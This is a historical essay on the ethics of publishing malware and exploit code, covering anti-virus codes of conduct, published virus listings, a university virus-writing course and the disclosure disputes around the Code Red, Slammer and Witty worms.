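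Kelty sees lasting ambivalence about the case. In his view, Morris forced people to fix security flaws by exploiting them publicly, and seems more like a well-meaning but incompetent hacker than a criminal one. Some evidence suggests that private warnings had failed. Eichin and Rochlis write that several people had told Berkeley about the mail program's debugging feature during an earlier release of its software, but the next release still had it switched on. Spafford passed on a second-hand report that Morris had told Carnegie Mellon staff about the user-lookup bug more than a year before the worm. After the outbreak, Berkeley checked its other network programs for the same kind of mistake, and programmers found and fixed more flaws.

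Spafford, writing before the trial, objected that Morris had never said he meant to demonstrate anything. His defenders had inferred that purpose from the program's behaviour. The code was also hard to reconcile with a public warning, because it hid itself and had no means of stopping. Some critics of the worm went beyond the evidence too. Al Thaler, who managed the National Science Foundation's network, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was a "mean-spirited, vicious thing", although its code contained nothing meant to destroy data.

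Spafford also rejected the argument that victims were to blame for leaving their machines open. Many sites lacked source code, money for new versions, or anyone able to install a repair, and he compared blaming them to blaming an arson victim for not building a fireproof house. According to his summary, Cornell's inquiry found that Morris had acted unethically and against university policy, and that his experience should have taught him better. The university suspended Morris for at least a year, but the inquiry did not want a punishment that would ruin his career in computing.

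Cornell's judgment is sound even if Morris meant well. Sommerfeld's harmless test proved that the user-lookup bug was dangerous, and Morris could have shown the same thing on a machine whose owner had agreed. If Berkeley had ignored that too, he could have published a description and a fix. Releasing the worm added urgency and publicity, but it put a heavy burden on people who had not agreed to it. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory found the worm on only one or two of its computers, yet its response team spent 500 hours on the incident and other staff spent another 1,000.

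## Published virus code and the anti-virus community's rule against writing viruses

The programmers who withheld the Internet worm's code in 1988 made that decision for one program. Over the next decade, viruses for personal computers multiplied, and the anti-virus community adopted a standing rule that its members should not write new viruses and should share samples of existing ones only with colleagues they had reason to trust.

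Professional groups have put versions of the rule in writing. EICAR, founded in 1991 as the European Institute for Computer Anti-Virus Research, requires its members to follow a code of conduct. According to EICAR's *Trust Worthiness* (2022), members may not publish information suitable for developing viruses, and may share it only with people and organisations that research or combat viruses responsibly. The Virus Test Center's *VTC Code of Conduct* (2001), for staff and students at the University of Hamburg, is stricter. An outside expert who wants a virus must argue convincingly that they need that particular virus to protect others, and there must be positive evidence that the expert is trustworthy. Members of the Center may question virus authors but may not work with them.

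The ban on writing viruses was less uniform than the ban on spreading them. The *Rules And Guidelines* of the Association of anti Virus Asia Researchers (AVAR) allow members to create and exchange viruses only for research and analysis.

Paul Ducklin of the anti-virus company Sophos explained in *The EICAR standard anti-virus test file* (1997) that researchers regularly received requests for virus samples. They could safely send encrypted copies to people they knew well, but he thought it irresponsible to supply anyone who asked. Strangers got the EICAR test file instead, a harmless file that anti-virus programs report as if it were a virus.

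### Why researchers treated viruses differently from exploits

Sarah Gordon, a researcher at IBM who studied virus writers, set out the reasons for the rule. Many of them told her they were doing research, or that they forced nobody to download their work. In *Virus Writers*, Gordon (1999) answered that research needs goals, guidelines and a sound method, and that people whose computers a virus reaches have not agreed to take part. She also reported the argument that an author who puts a virus on a website cannot control what others do with it.

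Her colleague David Chess explained why publishing a virus was worse than publishing an exploit. If a vendor has ignored a private report, a researcher can defend publishing an exploit as a last resort to get the bug fixed. But "viruses don't go away when you just fix a bug", Chess told Gordon. Cohen's viruses, for example, had exploited no bug. Gordon thought anyone who wanted to expose a weakness in Microsoft's products should do it privately and leave out any code that copies itself.

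That advice assumes that a demonstration loses little without self-copying. The security expert Padgett Peterson, quoted by Gordon in the specialist journal Virus Bulletin (1999), said he had never seen a virus do anything, other than be a virus, that could not be done more easily and reliably without one. That exception matters because some demonstrations are meant to show the spread itself.

Gordon did not want the rule to become law. In 2000 Peter Tippett, a security executive, urged the US Congress to make it illegal to create viruses. In her doctoral thesis, *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* (Ford, 2006), submitted as Sarah Gordon Ford, Gordon called the idea of outlawing all self-copying code outrageous. Such a law would technically ban an installer that copies itself to a new disk, as well as some defensive work. When virus writers released kits that let people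 without programming skills make viruses, researchers could use a kit to produce a large batch, look for common features, and then delete the batch. She also doubted that the law would deter many virus writers, since young people take more notice of friends and family than of the threat of prosecution.

### Burger's listing and Ludwig's book

Ralf Burger's *Computer Viruses: A High-Tech Disease*, published in Germany in the late 1980s and later in the United States, included the source code of a virus called Vienna. According to F-Secure, a Finnish anti-virus company, the printed version was slightly less harmful than the original because it infected files in only one directory. Some people who used the listing removed that limit.

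By July 1990 Jim Bates, who analysed viruses for Virus Bulletin, had 17 different samples that he attributed directly to the listing. He reported that at least five differed because of the assembler, the program that turns source code into machine code (Virus Bulletin, 1990). This is good evidence that they came from the listing, because readers who typed it in and used different assemblers would get slightly different programs, while someone passing on an existing copy of Vienna would not need to assemble it again. Other samples, notably a group from Bulgaria, showed deliberate efforts to shrink the virus. Vienna was usually between 623 and 670 bytes long, and the shortest reworked version was 353 bytes. F-Secure later listed variants from Portugal, Bulgaria and Poland, and some of the Bulgarian ones formatted the victim's hard disk.

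Burger withheld the source code of another virus, VIRDEM, which he offered as a demonstration. It infected only floppy disks in one drive and made users play a guessing game before their program would run. He explained that anyone with the source could change what the virus did, and dangerous versions might suddenly be everywhere. Bates easily took the compiled program apart and judged it almost as dangerous as the source would have been. He also found that VIRDEM damaged large files beyond repair, although Burger had claimed that infected programs kept working.

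Virus Bulletin (1991) held Burger responsible for two families of viruses. It warned his American publisher in writing that it considered the link to later outbreaks proven, but gave no number of victims. The year before, Bates had gone further and called for a law against publishing virus source code, which he considered as damaging as producing viruses.

Counting variants is a poor way to measure damage. In a note that the journal reprinted in 1991, Chess wrote that IBM had a few hundred viruses in its collection but knew of only about 50 that had ever bothered a user. Viruses known only from collections rarely turned up on users' machines later. Ross Greenberg, who sold anti-virus software, replied that he had asked about 100 people at a computer fair whether they had ever had a virus, and about 80 raised their hands. He then told those who had caught one of three common viruses to lower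 their hands, and one stayed up. That person had caught a fourth virus, and none of the four was Vienna.

The variants did take up defenders' time. Bates complained that each one made viruses harder to recognize and remove. The journal's editor also argued against ignoring viruses found only in collections, because they were circulating on bulletin boards and supposedly extinct ones had come back. Burger's listing clearly led to new viruses, but there is little evidence that it harmed many users.

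The case against Mark Ludwig is stronger. Ludwig, a physicist who ran a small publishing company in Arizona, published *The Little Black Book of Computer Viruses* in 1991. He told Dark Fiber, in *Interview with Mark Ludwig*, that he had been curious about viruses and that anti-virus researchers would only say he shouldn't have them. One virus in the book, Stealth, spread poorly. Critics first called the book dangerous, then mocked its viruses as poor work. In response, Ludwig made Stealth more infectious for the third printing and thanked one of the critics in the back of the book.

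By May 1996 F-Secure knew of 13 variants of the virus. It said the one from Ludwig's third printing was especially common all over the world because the source code had been published. The published virus itself had infected people's computers, apparently in many countries, although F-Secure gave no count of infected machines. Ludwig said he had not really intended the virus to get out, but his first reaction to the news was "Divine justice!" A few variants offered to encrypt the user's disk as a useful service, but F-Secure found dangerous programming errors in them.

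Ludwig's story, if accurate, also reflects badly on his critics. Gordon reported that some anti-virus researchers had insulted virus writers or said they were too stupid to make a virus do a certain thing, and that a virus that did it, or was meant to, would appear soon afterwards.

### Melissa, Cabir and criminal reuse

In March 1999 a virus called Melissa spread by e-mail inside Word documents. Nate Lawson, who had helped fend it off, posted its code to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. Virus researchers sent him angry messages and what he called veiled threats. He replied the next day in *Malicious code detection and full disclosure* (Lawson, 1999).

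Lawson's main defence was that he had revealed nothing. Melissa was a macro, a small program that Word reads directly from its source, so any of the 100,000 or more people who had received it could read the code. Some critics objected that he had created a new variant by changing the layout. He answered that if extra spaces could defeat a scanner, the scanner was at fault. He also pointed out that two large anti-virus companies had each left important details out of their descriptions, and that other people could use the code to check his analysis.

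Lawson called the Internet worm "a perfect parallel" and recommended *With Microscope and Tweezers*, by Eichin and Rochlis. The comparison only partly supports him. People urgently needed to know whether Melissa did anything destructive, as they had with the worm in 1988. But Eichin and Rochlis had refused to release their source code because few people could reconstruct it, whereas Melissa's victims already had the source. Lawson's first argument, that the posting added almost nothing to what attackers could get, was therefore stronger. His reply came too early to show whether anyone used the posting to make new variants.

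A member of the virus-writing group 29A created Cabir, a worm that spread between mobile phones over Bluetooth, in 2004, and it first circulated among virus writers. In December, several slightly different versions appeared within a few days. *Cabir source code published*, on the anti-virus company Kaspersky's site Securelist, then reported that the source code for these versions was on the Internet. Until then, as far as Kaspersky knew, only a limited number of people had been able to get Cabir's source code. According to eWeek's *Source Code for Cabir Cell Phone Worm Released*, Cabir had been found in the wild in seven countries, and F-Secure had detected at least seven variants that month.

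Anti-virus companies disagreed about whose code it was. Kaspersky thought someone had obtained 29A's code before the group could publish it in its magazine. According to LinuxSecurity's *Phone Worm Source Code Out, Expect More Threats*, Sophos had found the code on a Brazilian programmer's website and believed it was the source for two recent variants, Cabir.H and Cabir.I, rather than 29A's original. The original came out soon afterwards, as Mikko Hypponen (2005) of F-Secure reported in *Original Cabir source code released too*.

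The Brazilian programmer also made Lasco.A, which spread by itself and infected installation files. He released its source code too, according to Internet News' *Lasco.A Poses New Mobile Threat*, and eWeek's *New Cell Phone Malware Packs Double Punch* reported that it shared its source code with Cabir. In February 2005, F-Secure announced that Cabir.H and Cabir.I had reached Santa Monica, California (Gray, 2005, *Cabir Hits U.S*). The original Cabir could spread to only one phone each time its host restarted, but these variants had no such limit.

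Cabir shows how easily other people can improve a worm once they have its source code. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing the code, because at least some of the variants were already spreading when Kaspersky found the public copy. Virus writers sharing the code privately could explain those variants just as well. In the week of the release, Kaspersky and F-Secure both predicted a wave of new versions, but their predictions don't establish how many appeared.

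Criminals have also reused code that security researchers published as a warning. In 2005 Derek Soeder of the security company eEye released BootRoot, a proof of concept that took control of a Windows computer as it started up. Criminals later used the same approach in Mebroot, and Virus Bulletin's *Your computer is now stoned (...again!)* (2008) found a large part of Mebroot's loader almost identical to BootRoot. Two other researchers released a similar program, Vbootkit, as open source. *Bootkits* (2014) notes that its release coincided with the first detection of Mebroot, but the timing alone does not show that Mebroot drew on Vbootkit. BootRoot did not copy itself, so its reuse shows that leaving out replication, as Gordon advised, does not stop criminals from using the rest of the code.

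Hidden Tear is a similar case to BootRoot. In 2015 the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published it as a working example of ransomware, software that locks people's files and demands payment. He labelled it educational, but the label did not restrict who could download the code, and criminals adapted it. The academics who built the ransomware prototype PromptLock had to consider the same problem ten years later.

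### The University of Calgary course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced that John Aycock, an assistant professor of computer science, would teach a course called "Computer Viruses and Malware". Students would analyse malicious programs, study the relevant law and ethics, and write their own viruses. In its press release, the university said the course would "focus on developing malicious software".

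Two linked groups of anti-virus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, protested in a public letter that more than 160 people in the industry eventually signed. As quoted in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, they argued that doctors do not create new viruses to understand existing ones. They said students could instead take apart well-known viruses, capture live ones on an isolated network, or write safe programs that demonstrated how an infection gets in without reproducing. They also thought the course would give students the message that virus writing was acceptable, and they described the escape of a virus as inevitable.

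The letter's signatories mentioned that most anti-virus developers had policies against hiring virus authors. This was not a direct threat to the students' careers, but a student choosing courses could reasonably take it as a warning. Not everyone in the field agreed. Doug Dagworthy, a research manager at a company in Buffalo, told eWeek that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed, and that he would bet on some of the graduates ending up at anti-virus companies. Cohen had made much the same argument against bans in 1984.

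Aycock and Barker (2004) described in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* how the university ran the course. They modelled their rules partly on those of biological laboratories, and reasoned that no technical barrier could stop a student from working on a virus at home. So about a tenth of the course dealt with law and another tenth with ethics before anyone entered the laboratory. Students signed a contract that the university's lawyers had drawn up, and those who preferred not to sign could move to another course.

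The laboratory was a brick-walled room behind two sets of card-key locks, with no network connection to the outside. Two cameras recorded who came and went. Students left phones and disks behind a line of bright tape near the door, and Aycock made a point of leaving his own phone there. They worked in pairs, and a machine started a session only after both partners had logged in, so breaking the rules took two people. Viruses ran inside a simulated computer that used a different operating system from its host machine.

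Students also had to build a safety mechanism into every malicious or self-copying program to stop it from working on other machines or after December 2003. Like the Xerox PARC worm's emergency stop, the mechanism was in every copy from the start. An expiry date also works on a copy that nobody can find or reach, but only if the students wrote the mechanism correctly.

Cohen and Gordon were among those who commented on the plans, and an outside firm reviewed the risks. After reviewers objected, Aycock and Barker dropped a plan to let students bring in disks. When the course ended, staff wiped the machines and cleared the printer's memory. Aycock and Barker admitted that they had no reliable way to reach the right people at anti-virus companies quickly if a virus escaped, and that they had not measured how well the non-technical safeguards worked.

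Five years later, Richard Ford and William Allen, who taught a course on malicious software at the Florida Institute of Technology, wrote in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008) that, as far as they could tell, neither Aycock's classes nor his students had done any immediate harm. This was their own opinion in an article for Virus Bulletin, and the journal had not investigated the matter. A few classes without a known accident count against the signatories' claim that an escape was inevitable, though they cannot show that the risk was zero.

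Ford and Allen still opposed the method. Students in their own course signed a promise not to write malicious code and learned from harmless programs and simulations. For example, a student could make a harmless change to the operating system to see how a virus hides. Ford and Allen reported good examination results and no incidents. They conceded that writing viruses probably helps to hold students' attention, but knew of no real study that had measured whether it teaches them more. They thought the risk was not worth taking when the benefit was unmeasured and a safer alternative was available. They also noted that protests brought virus-writing classes far more publicity than their own course received.

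Calgary's precautions were unusual. Gordon knew of a computer science course whose teachers encouraged students to develop viruses on insecure networks. The signatories would have had a much stronger case against that course, but in their letter they objected to virus writing itself and gave little weight to where the viruses would run.

Burger and Ludwig published working code in books that anyone could buy, and could not recall it or correct its mistakes. Aycock, by contrast, knew his students by name and kept their programs in one room until staff erased them. The students kept only the skills they had learned. Ford and Allen considered the worry about those skills the weakest objection to such classes, because it applies equally to any course that teaches low-level programming well.

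By 2005 opinion had softened somewhat. When Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware, the head of one security company said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how they worked, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. A laboratory manager at another company still thought the course would tempt students to misuse what they learned.

### Did the rule protect the vendors?

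Critics suspected that anti-virus companies had a commercial reason to keep others out. Scott Cruzen, a reader whose reply appeared in Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003), did not expect the companies to look for lasting solutions while customers paid them for constant updates. George Ledin, who taught virus writing at Sonoma State University in California, implied that the companies were obstructing independent research. Ford and Allen disagreed with his teaching method but admitted that many users saw the industry as almost a parasite.

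The suspicion explains only part of the rule. eWeek reported in 2003 that the groups behind the Calgary letter mainly represented people who looked after large numbers of users, although some members worked for vendors. EICAR's code also restricts vendors' own marketing by forbidding members to exploit people's fears or to advertise that a product recognises "all known and unknown viruses".

Some insiders also failed to keep the rule. Virus Bulletin reported in 1991 that researchers were accidentally creating variants, because viruses sometimes became corrupted as collections travelled between continents but still worked. Ten years later, a contributor to the magazine complained that security companies were putting virus code on their websites with explanatory comments.

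The complaint about testing has more substance, because outsiders had a harder time getting virus samples than anti-virus companies did. Nicob (2004), a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list, wrote that employees of these companies exchanged samples every day, and that there was also a formal exchange on the site of the WildList, a register of viruses found in the wild. In *Malware collecting*, a mailing-list post, a security researcher with about seven years' experience described the anti-virus community as fairly insular because companies shared samples only with one another and with the organisations that evaluated their products.

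An outsider who wanted to test a product usually got the EICAR file. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) explains that the file is meant to check that security software is installed and active. It cannot show which of two products catches more real viruses. Harley, Myers and Willems, who all worked in the industry, asked in *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (2010) whether the file suited the range of uses their colleagues recommended it for.

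Access to a virus collection also determined what a test could measure. In 1991 Virus Bulletin gave the scanner VET a detection score of just under 10 per cent, the lowest of any it had reviewed. VET's maker objected that few of the viruses in the test had ever infected a customer. A buyer without a collection could not tell whether the scanner was poor or the test didn't reflect real infections.

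Existing samples are not enough to test how a scanner copes with a virus it has never seen. The most direct method is to make new viruses, as the American magazine Consumer Reports did. A columnist for eWeek thought the industry's horror was an overreaction, because test viruses had no notorious history of escaping and people who developed exploits had done far more damage to bystanders. Ford and Allen would answer that scientists already know the limits of scanners that search for known patterns, so nobody needs a new virus to prove them. That is true of scanners in general, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two of them.

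Gordon, who had worked inside the community for years, concluded in her thesis that its isolation had stifled scientific work on many of the most pressing questions. Keeping samples secret need not have stifled that work. The Hamburg code's criteria are an applicant's expertise, need and trustworthiness, none of which requires a job at an anti-virus company. A university or a testing body could have applied the same criteria to independent testers and lent them samples for use in a closed laboratory, without making any virus public.

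## Code Red, Slammer, Witty and the dispute over publishing exploits

Unlike the anti-virus community, people who found software flaws in the 1990s increasingly posted their findings, sometimes with a working exploit, to the Bugtraq mailing list, which Scott Chasin had started in 1993.

Many people who found security flaws had lost patience with reporting them privately. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), writing in *Crypto-Gram*, they used to tell only the vendor. After CERT opened in 1988, they could report to it instead, and CERT checked the flaw, alerted the vendor and published once a fix was ready. Because nothing became public before then, vendors had little reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared those who had announced a flaw without giving details. Schneier ran a security company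 and favoured disclosure, so his account is one-sided, but it is consistent with Berkeley's failure to act on warnings about its mail program before the Internet worm.

Schneier thought publication had to include code. A vendor could deny a vague report and call a technical one theoretical, but could not easily dismiss a working program. He gave the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in an Intel system for encrypting video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and customers had to decide whom to believe. Code also lets people check that a patch fixes the flaw.

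Schneier pictured the dispute as a graph of danger over time, and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Danger rises as more people learn of a flaw, and jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled people can use. It falls after a patch is released, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. Advocates of secrecy try to limit how high the danger rises, while advocates of disclosure try to shorten the time it lasts. Both sides could test their ideas against three worms that appeared between 2001 and 2004.

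### Code Red

In May 2001 the security company eEye told Microsoft about a flaw in its web server software, then waited for a patch. Microsoft released one on 18 June. Microsoft's *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001) urged administrators to install it immediately. eEye published a detailed advisory the same day. The Code Red worm appeared 24 days later, on 12 July.

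The first version of Code Red spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July someone released a version without the mistake, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to CAIDA, a group in San Diego that measures Internet traffic. eWeek's *Code Red Worm Exposes Security Flaws* reported that CERT and the FBI's infrastructure protection centre issued no warning until late that day.

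Critics blamed eEye. In PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation said the company had published too much and noted that it sold a product to protect the same web server. Marc Maiffret of eEye replied that people needed the details to check Microsoft's patch and update their detection systems. He also said an almost identical worm using an older flaw had appeared in February. Tim Toole, one of two administrators who had found that worm at Sandia National Laboratories, thought its author had waited for a new flaw and adapted the program to it.

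The best evidence in eEye's favour came from Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq. Levy (2001) explained in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* that Code Red attacked the flaw by a different, more sophisticated method than the one in eEye's advisory. The announcement had apparently prompted someone to release the worm, but Microsoft's own bulletin could have done that just as well. Levy added that someone had written a worm for the older flaw even though no details of it had been public. Meanwhile, few makers of scanners and detection systems had updated their products to find that flaw. This is a real drawback of secrecy, but the example is less clear-cut than he suggested, because PCWorld reported that Microsoft had patched the older flaw in June 1999, so an attacker could have studied the patch.

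Smith also complained that eEye published an analysis of how the worm worked after the outbreak began. The faster version appeared within days, which is consistent with someone having used the analysis to write it. But the original author also had an obvious reason to correct a mistake that was limiting the worm's spread, and nobody established who corrected it.

### Culp's essay against "information anarchy"

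In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the security community for Code Red and four other recent worms. He argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) that researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws were supplying blueprints for weapons. He said that all five worms used published techniques, and that some contained the same code, or even the same file names, as the published instructions.

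Culp then disputed the arguments for publishing exploits. He argued that administrators need a patch or a workaround and don't need to know how the flaw works, just as someone with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one. He also argued that publishing exploits had not scared people into patching, since fixes for some of these flaws had been available for as much as a year and few people had installed them. Finally, he said vendors would become less open about flaws if openness inevitably led to attacks.

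Culp thought researchers could still discuss flaws, but that they should first tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do, and how to stop it. He would also let them release testing tools that only a legitimate administrator could use. He accepted that clever attackers would go on writing worms, but he wanted to make it harder for novices.

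Levy's analysis had already contradicted Culp on Code Red, the first worm on Culp's list. A contributor to the mailing list Information Security News asked Culp for the data behind his claim about all five worms, and his essay contains none. His point about patching is stronger, because the worms found hundreds of thousands of unpatched machines. But this doesn't show that publication had no effect, because nobody knew how many people would have patched without it.

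Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001) replied that Culp "has entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". Schneier made the same joke and argued that silence leaves users exposed without their knowing it, because programmers create the flaws and attackers have sometimes known about them for months or years before the vendor found out. He also noted that Culp had not promised to fix bugs quickly if researchers reported them privately.

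Schneier did agree with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, and he thought it might be criminal. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. But he defended demonstration code, and admitted that the difference between demonstration code and an easy-to-use exploit was sometimes a matter of marketing. For example, one program for breaking weak passwords began as a hacker's tool and was later sold as a product for network administrators.

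The two men also disagreed about who should hear about vulnerabilities first. Microsoft proposed a 30-day period of secrecy. At the time, CERT gave vendors 45 days but told paying subscribers at once. Schneier disliked creating a group of insiders. Levy argued more bluntly that exploits had leaked from smaller groups before, and that any attacker with a business name, a post office box and a website could, at least in theory, buy advance notice through CERT's Internet Security Alliance for $2,500 a year.

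### Slammer

Slammer, 15 months later, would have given Culp a much better example. In May 2002 David Litchfield, co-founder of the British company NGSSoftware, found several flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server while testing a bank's database servers at its request. Litchfield recalled in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010) that he wrote an exploit, sent it to Microsoft with a short explanation, and used it on the bank's servers. Microsoft agreed that he could speak at the Black Hat security conference and released a patch in July. There, in August, he demonstrated and published the code, and warned that anyone who didn't install the patch might be helping the next big worm.

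On 25 January 2003, six months after the patch, someone released Slammer. It had no destructive payload. It was tiny and did not wait for a reply from one machine before trying the next, so each copy could send itself out as fast as its network connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

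Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, used traffic records from several networks, including an unused block of addresses at the University of Wisconsin where almost anything that arrived had to be a scan. They estimated that:

- after about three minutes, the worm was making more than 55 million scans a second across the Internet;
- within ten minutes, it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines;
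- in the first half hour, their monitors saw 74,856 infected addresses, which is a lower bound because mistakes in the worm kept some copies from ever scanning the monitored networks.

Many sites began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but barely limited the infection, which was nearly complete before the first filters went up. The traffic cut off whole sites, stopped cash machines, led to cancelled flights and disabled terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. In 2002, researchers had forecast worms this fast, and Slammer was the first actual example.

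Four days after the Slammer outbreak, Litchfield told Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his demonstration code as a template. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues also listed code borrowed from a published exploit among the worm's parts in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. Litchfield's program gave an attacker control of one server, and the worm's author added the code that made it copy itself. Some people had blamed a Chinese hacking group because of a peculiarity in the code that Litchfield recognised as his own.

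Litchfield judged that the worm's author clearly knew how to write such exploits, and that using Litchfield's own code as a template had saved "around 20 or so minutes". He had a reason to give a low estimate, but this one is plausible because writing the code that made the worm spread also took skill. Litchfield's template therefore helped this attacker little, though it could have helped a less skilled one far more.

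Litchfield was shaken all the same. He wrote that a future worm might disable an emergency service and kill someone, and that he did not want to have contributed. He was due to speak about another Microsoft flaw at another conference in February, and no longer knew whether to publish the code or even discuss the problem. In *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research*, Jason Coombs (2003) urged him to carry on, and argued that Slammer had been useful because it showed which machines most needed attention. Hundreds of others wrote to encourage him. Fisher (2003) reported in *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* that by 5 February Litchfield had decided to keep publishing. He reasoned that attackers already shared exploits among themselves, that defenders had to learn from something, and that executives often took a flaw seriously only after their own administrator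 had demonstrated it with a proof of concept.

His later figures cast doubt on that last reason. From his work testing clients' systems, Litchfield guessed that nine out of ten SQL Servers had lacked the patch before Slammer and one in ten lacked it afterwards. If that is even roughly right, the patch, the conference talk, the working exploit and an explicit warning of a worm had together led only a small minority to patch in six months, and the attack led most of the rest to do so. Litchfield had asked in 2003 for a survey of why people had or hadn't patched. Without one, nobody can say how much his code added to the effect of Microsoft's bulletin.

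### Witty

The Witty worm appeared a year after Slammer, even though eEye had roughly followed the practice that Slammer seemed to support, which was publishing a description of the vulnerability but withholding the exploit code.

On 8 March 2004, eEye found a flaw in firewall products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). According to Weaver and Ellis, in *Reflections on Witty*, ISS released fixed versions the next day, and on 18 March eEye published an advisory that described the flaw only at a high level. The Witty worm was spreading by the evening of 19 March. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called this the shortest known interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the release of a worm that exploited it.

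Only about 12,000 machines among more than four billion addresses were vulnerable to Witty, yet it infected most of them in 45 minutes. Unlike Slammer, it overwrote random parts of its victims' disks until they failed. Half of the infected machines were inactive within 12 hours, many probably because the worm had crashed them. The worm got in through a security product that every victim had installed. Shannon and Moore concluded that it was unreasonable to keep expecting ordinary users to watch for alerts and patch at once.

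The speed raised the suspicion that Witty's author had not started from the advisory. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning to find, and inferred that the author had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled the machines. In 2005 other researchers tentatively concluded that the author was probably an insider at ISS, as Bellovin (2005) reported in *analysis of the Witty worm*.

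Errata Security (2014) disputed that the worm's author had used a prepared list. Many of the early victims were Army systems that monitored all the traffic on very large networks, so a packet sent to any address on such a network could infect them. A worm scanning at random would reach those systems within seconds and ordinary computers much later. Errata Security also traced which machines had infected which, using scraps of memory that each copy of the worm sent with itself, and found only two that the author had infected directly. A prepared list would have produced many more. This is good evidence against the list, and it removes one sign of inside knowledge, but it doesn't identify the author. An outsider would have had ten days to work from the repaired software, or one day to work from the advisory.

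| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix available | 18 June 2001 | July 2002 | 9 March 2004 |
| Advisory or talk | 18 June 2001 | August 2002 | 18 March 2004 |
| What the finder released | Detailed description of an attack | Working exploit | Outline of the flaw |
| Outbreak | 12 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 19 March 2004 |
| Time from fix to worm | 24 days | About six months | 10 days |
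| Machines infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Use of the finder's material | None found in the method of attack | Template for part of the code | None established |

Slammer appeared months longer after disclosure than Code Red or Witty did, though it should have appeared soonest if published exploit code determined the timing. Three cases are too few to rule out an effect, and a worm's timing also depends on when someone chooses to write one. In all three cases, the vendor had released a fix before the worm appeared, but many users had not installed it.

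### Granick's case against restrictions

In *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (2005), Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford, separated three kinds of restriction that people tended to argue about together: limits on who hears about a flaw, when they hear, and how much they are told.

She thought it was unworkable to restrict who received the information. Banks and power companies might have a claim to early warning, but every business depends on its computers, so there is no principled place to draw the line. The information would also leak, giving those who had it an advantage over everyone else. Delaying publication made more sense to her, but only until the patch came out, because a patch shows a skilled attacker where the hole was. Delay also made sense only if few attackers already knew of the flaw, which nobody can check.

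The argument over content is harder because code is both an explanation and a tool. Readers of a paper on how to synthesise the polio virus would still need a laboratory, whereas an exploit may work as soon as someone downloads it. Granick answered that defenders need the same code to test patches, adjust firewalls and write rules that detect attacks. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security, had said that exploit code would probably put far more people at risk than would use it to protect themselves. His comparison leaves out people protected indirectly, since one company that turns an exploit into a detection rule may protect all its customers.

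Granick's point about patches holds for capable attackers, and Witty is consistent with it. It is weaker for the novices Culp had in mind, who cannot reverse-engineer a patch.

Granick's warning about law has held up better. The recording industry had threatened a Princeton professor, Ed Felten, with legal action over a paper on flaws in a system for protecting digital music, and Hewlett-Packard had threatened researchers who published a flaw in its operating system. Both threats relied on the copyright law that had worried Ferguson. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which required members to outlaw tools made mainly for breaking into computers, had no exception for authorised testing until security professionals lobbied for one. Granick feared that vendors would use such rules to hide poor products from customers and competitors, and this had already begun in the copyright cases.

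She was also wary of the sums people quoted to justify restrictions. One consultancy put the cost of a single e-mail worm in 2004 at $38.5 billion, more than nine times the official estimate for a hurricane that killed over 40 people. The $2.6 billion figure for Code Red and its later strains, which Moore, Shannon and Brown repeated in *Code-Red*, deserves similar caution.

### The settlement on deadlines

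While the dispute continued, researchers were working out a compromise. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote a disclosure policy that others could adopt. The finder of a flaw tells the vendor first and allows five days for a reply. The finder then keeps quiet for as long as the vendor is working on the flaw and staying in touch. If the vendor ignores the report, the finder is free to publish. This rewards vendors for working on a repair, and nobody has to guess in advance how long it should take.

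Agreement on anything more formal took longer. In August 2001 Russ Cooper, who moderated a Windows security mailing list, proposed a Responsible Disclosure Forum to assess new flaws (Fisher, 2001, *Policing the Virus Defenders*). Early in 2002 two researchers, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, took a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the Internet's technical standards and decided it was the wrong place to standardise human behaviour. In 2003 a group of vendors and researchers that included Microsoft recommended waiting 30 days. By then, Granick wrote, many if not most researchers held back proof-of-concept code while a vendor was really working on a patch. eEye and some others withheld full details however long the patch took.

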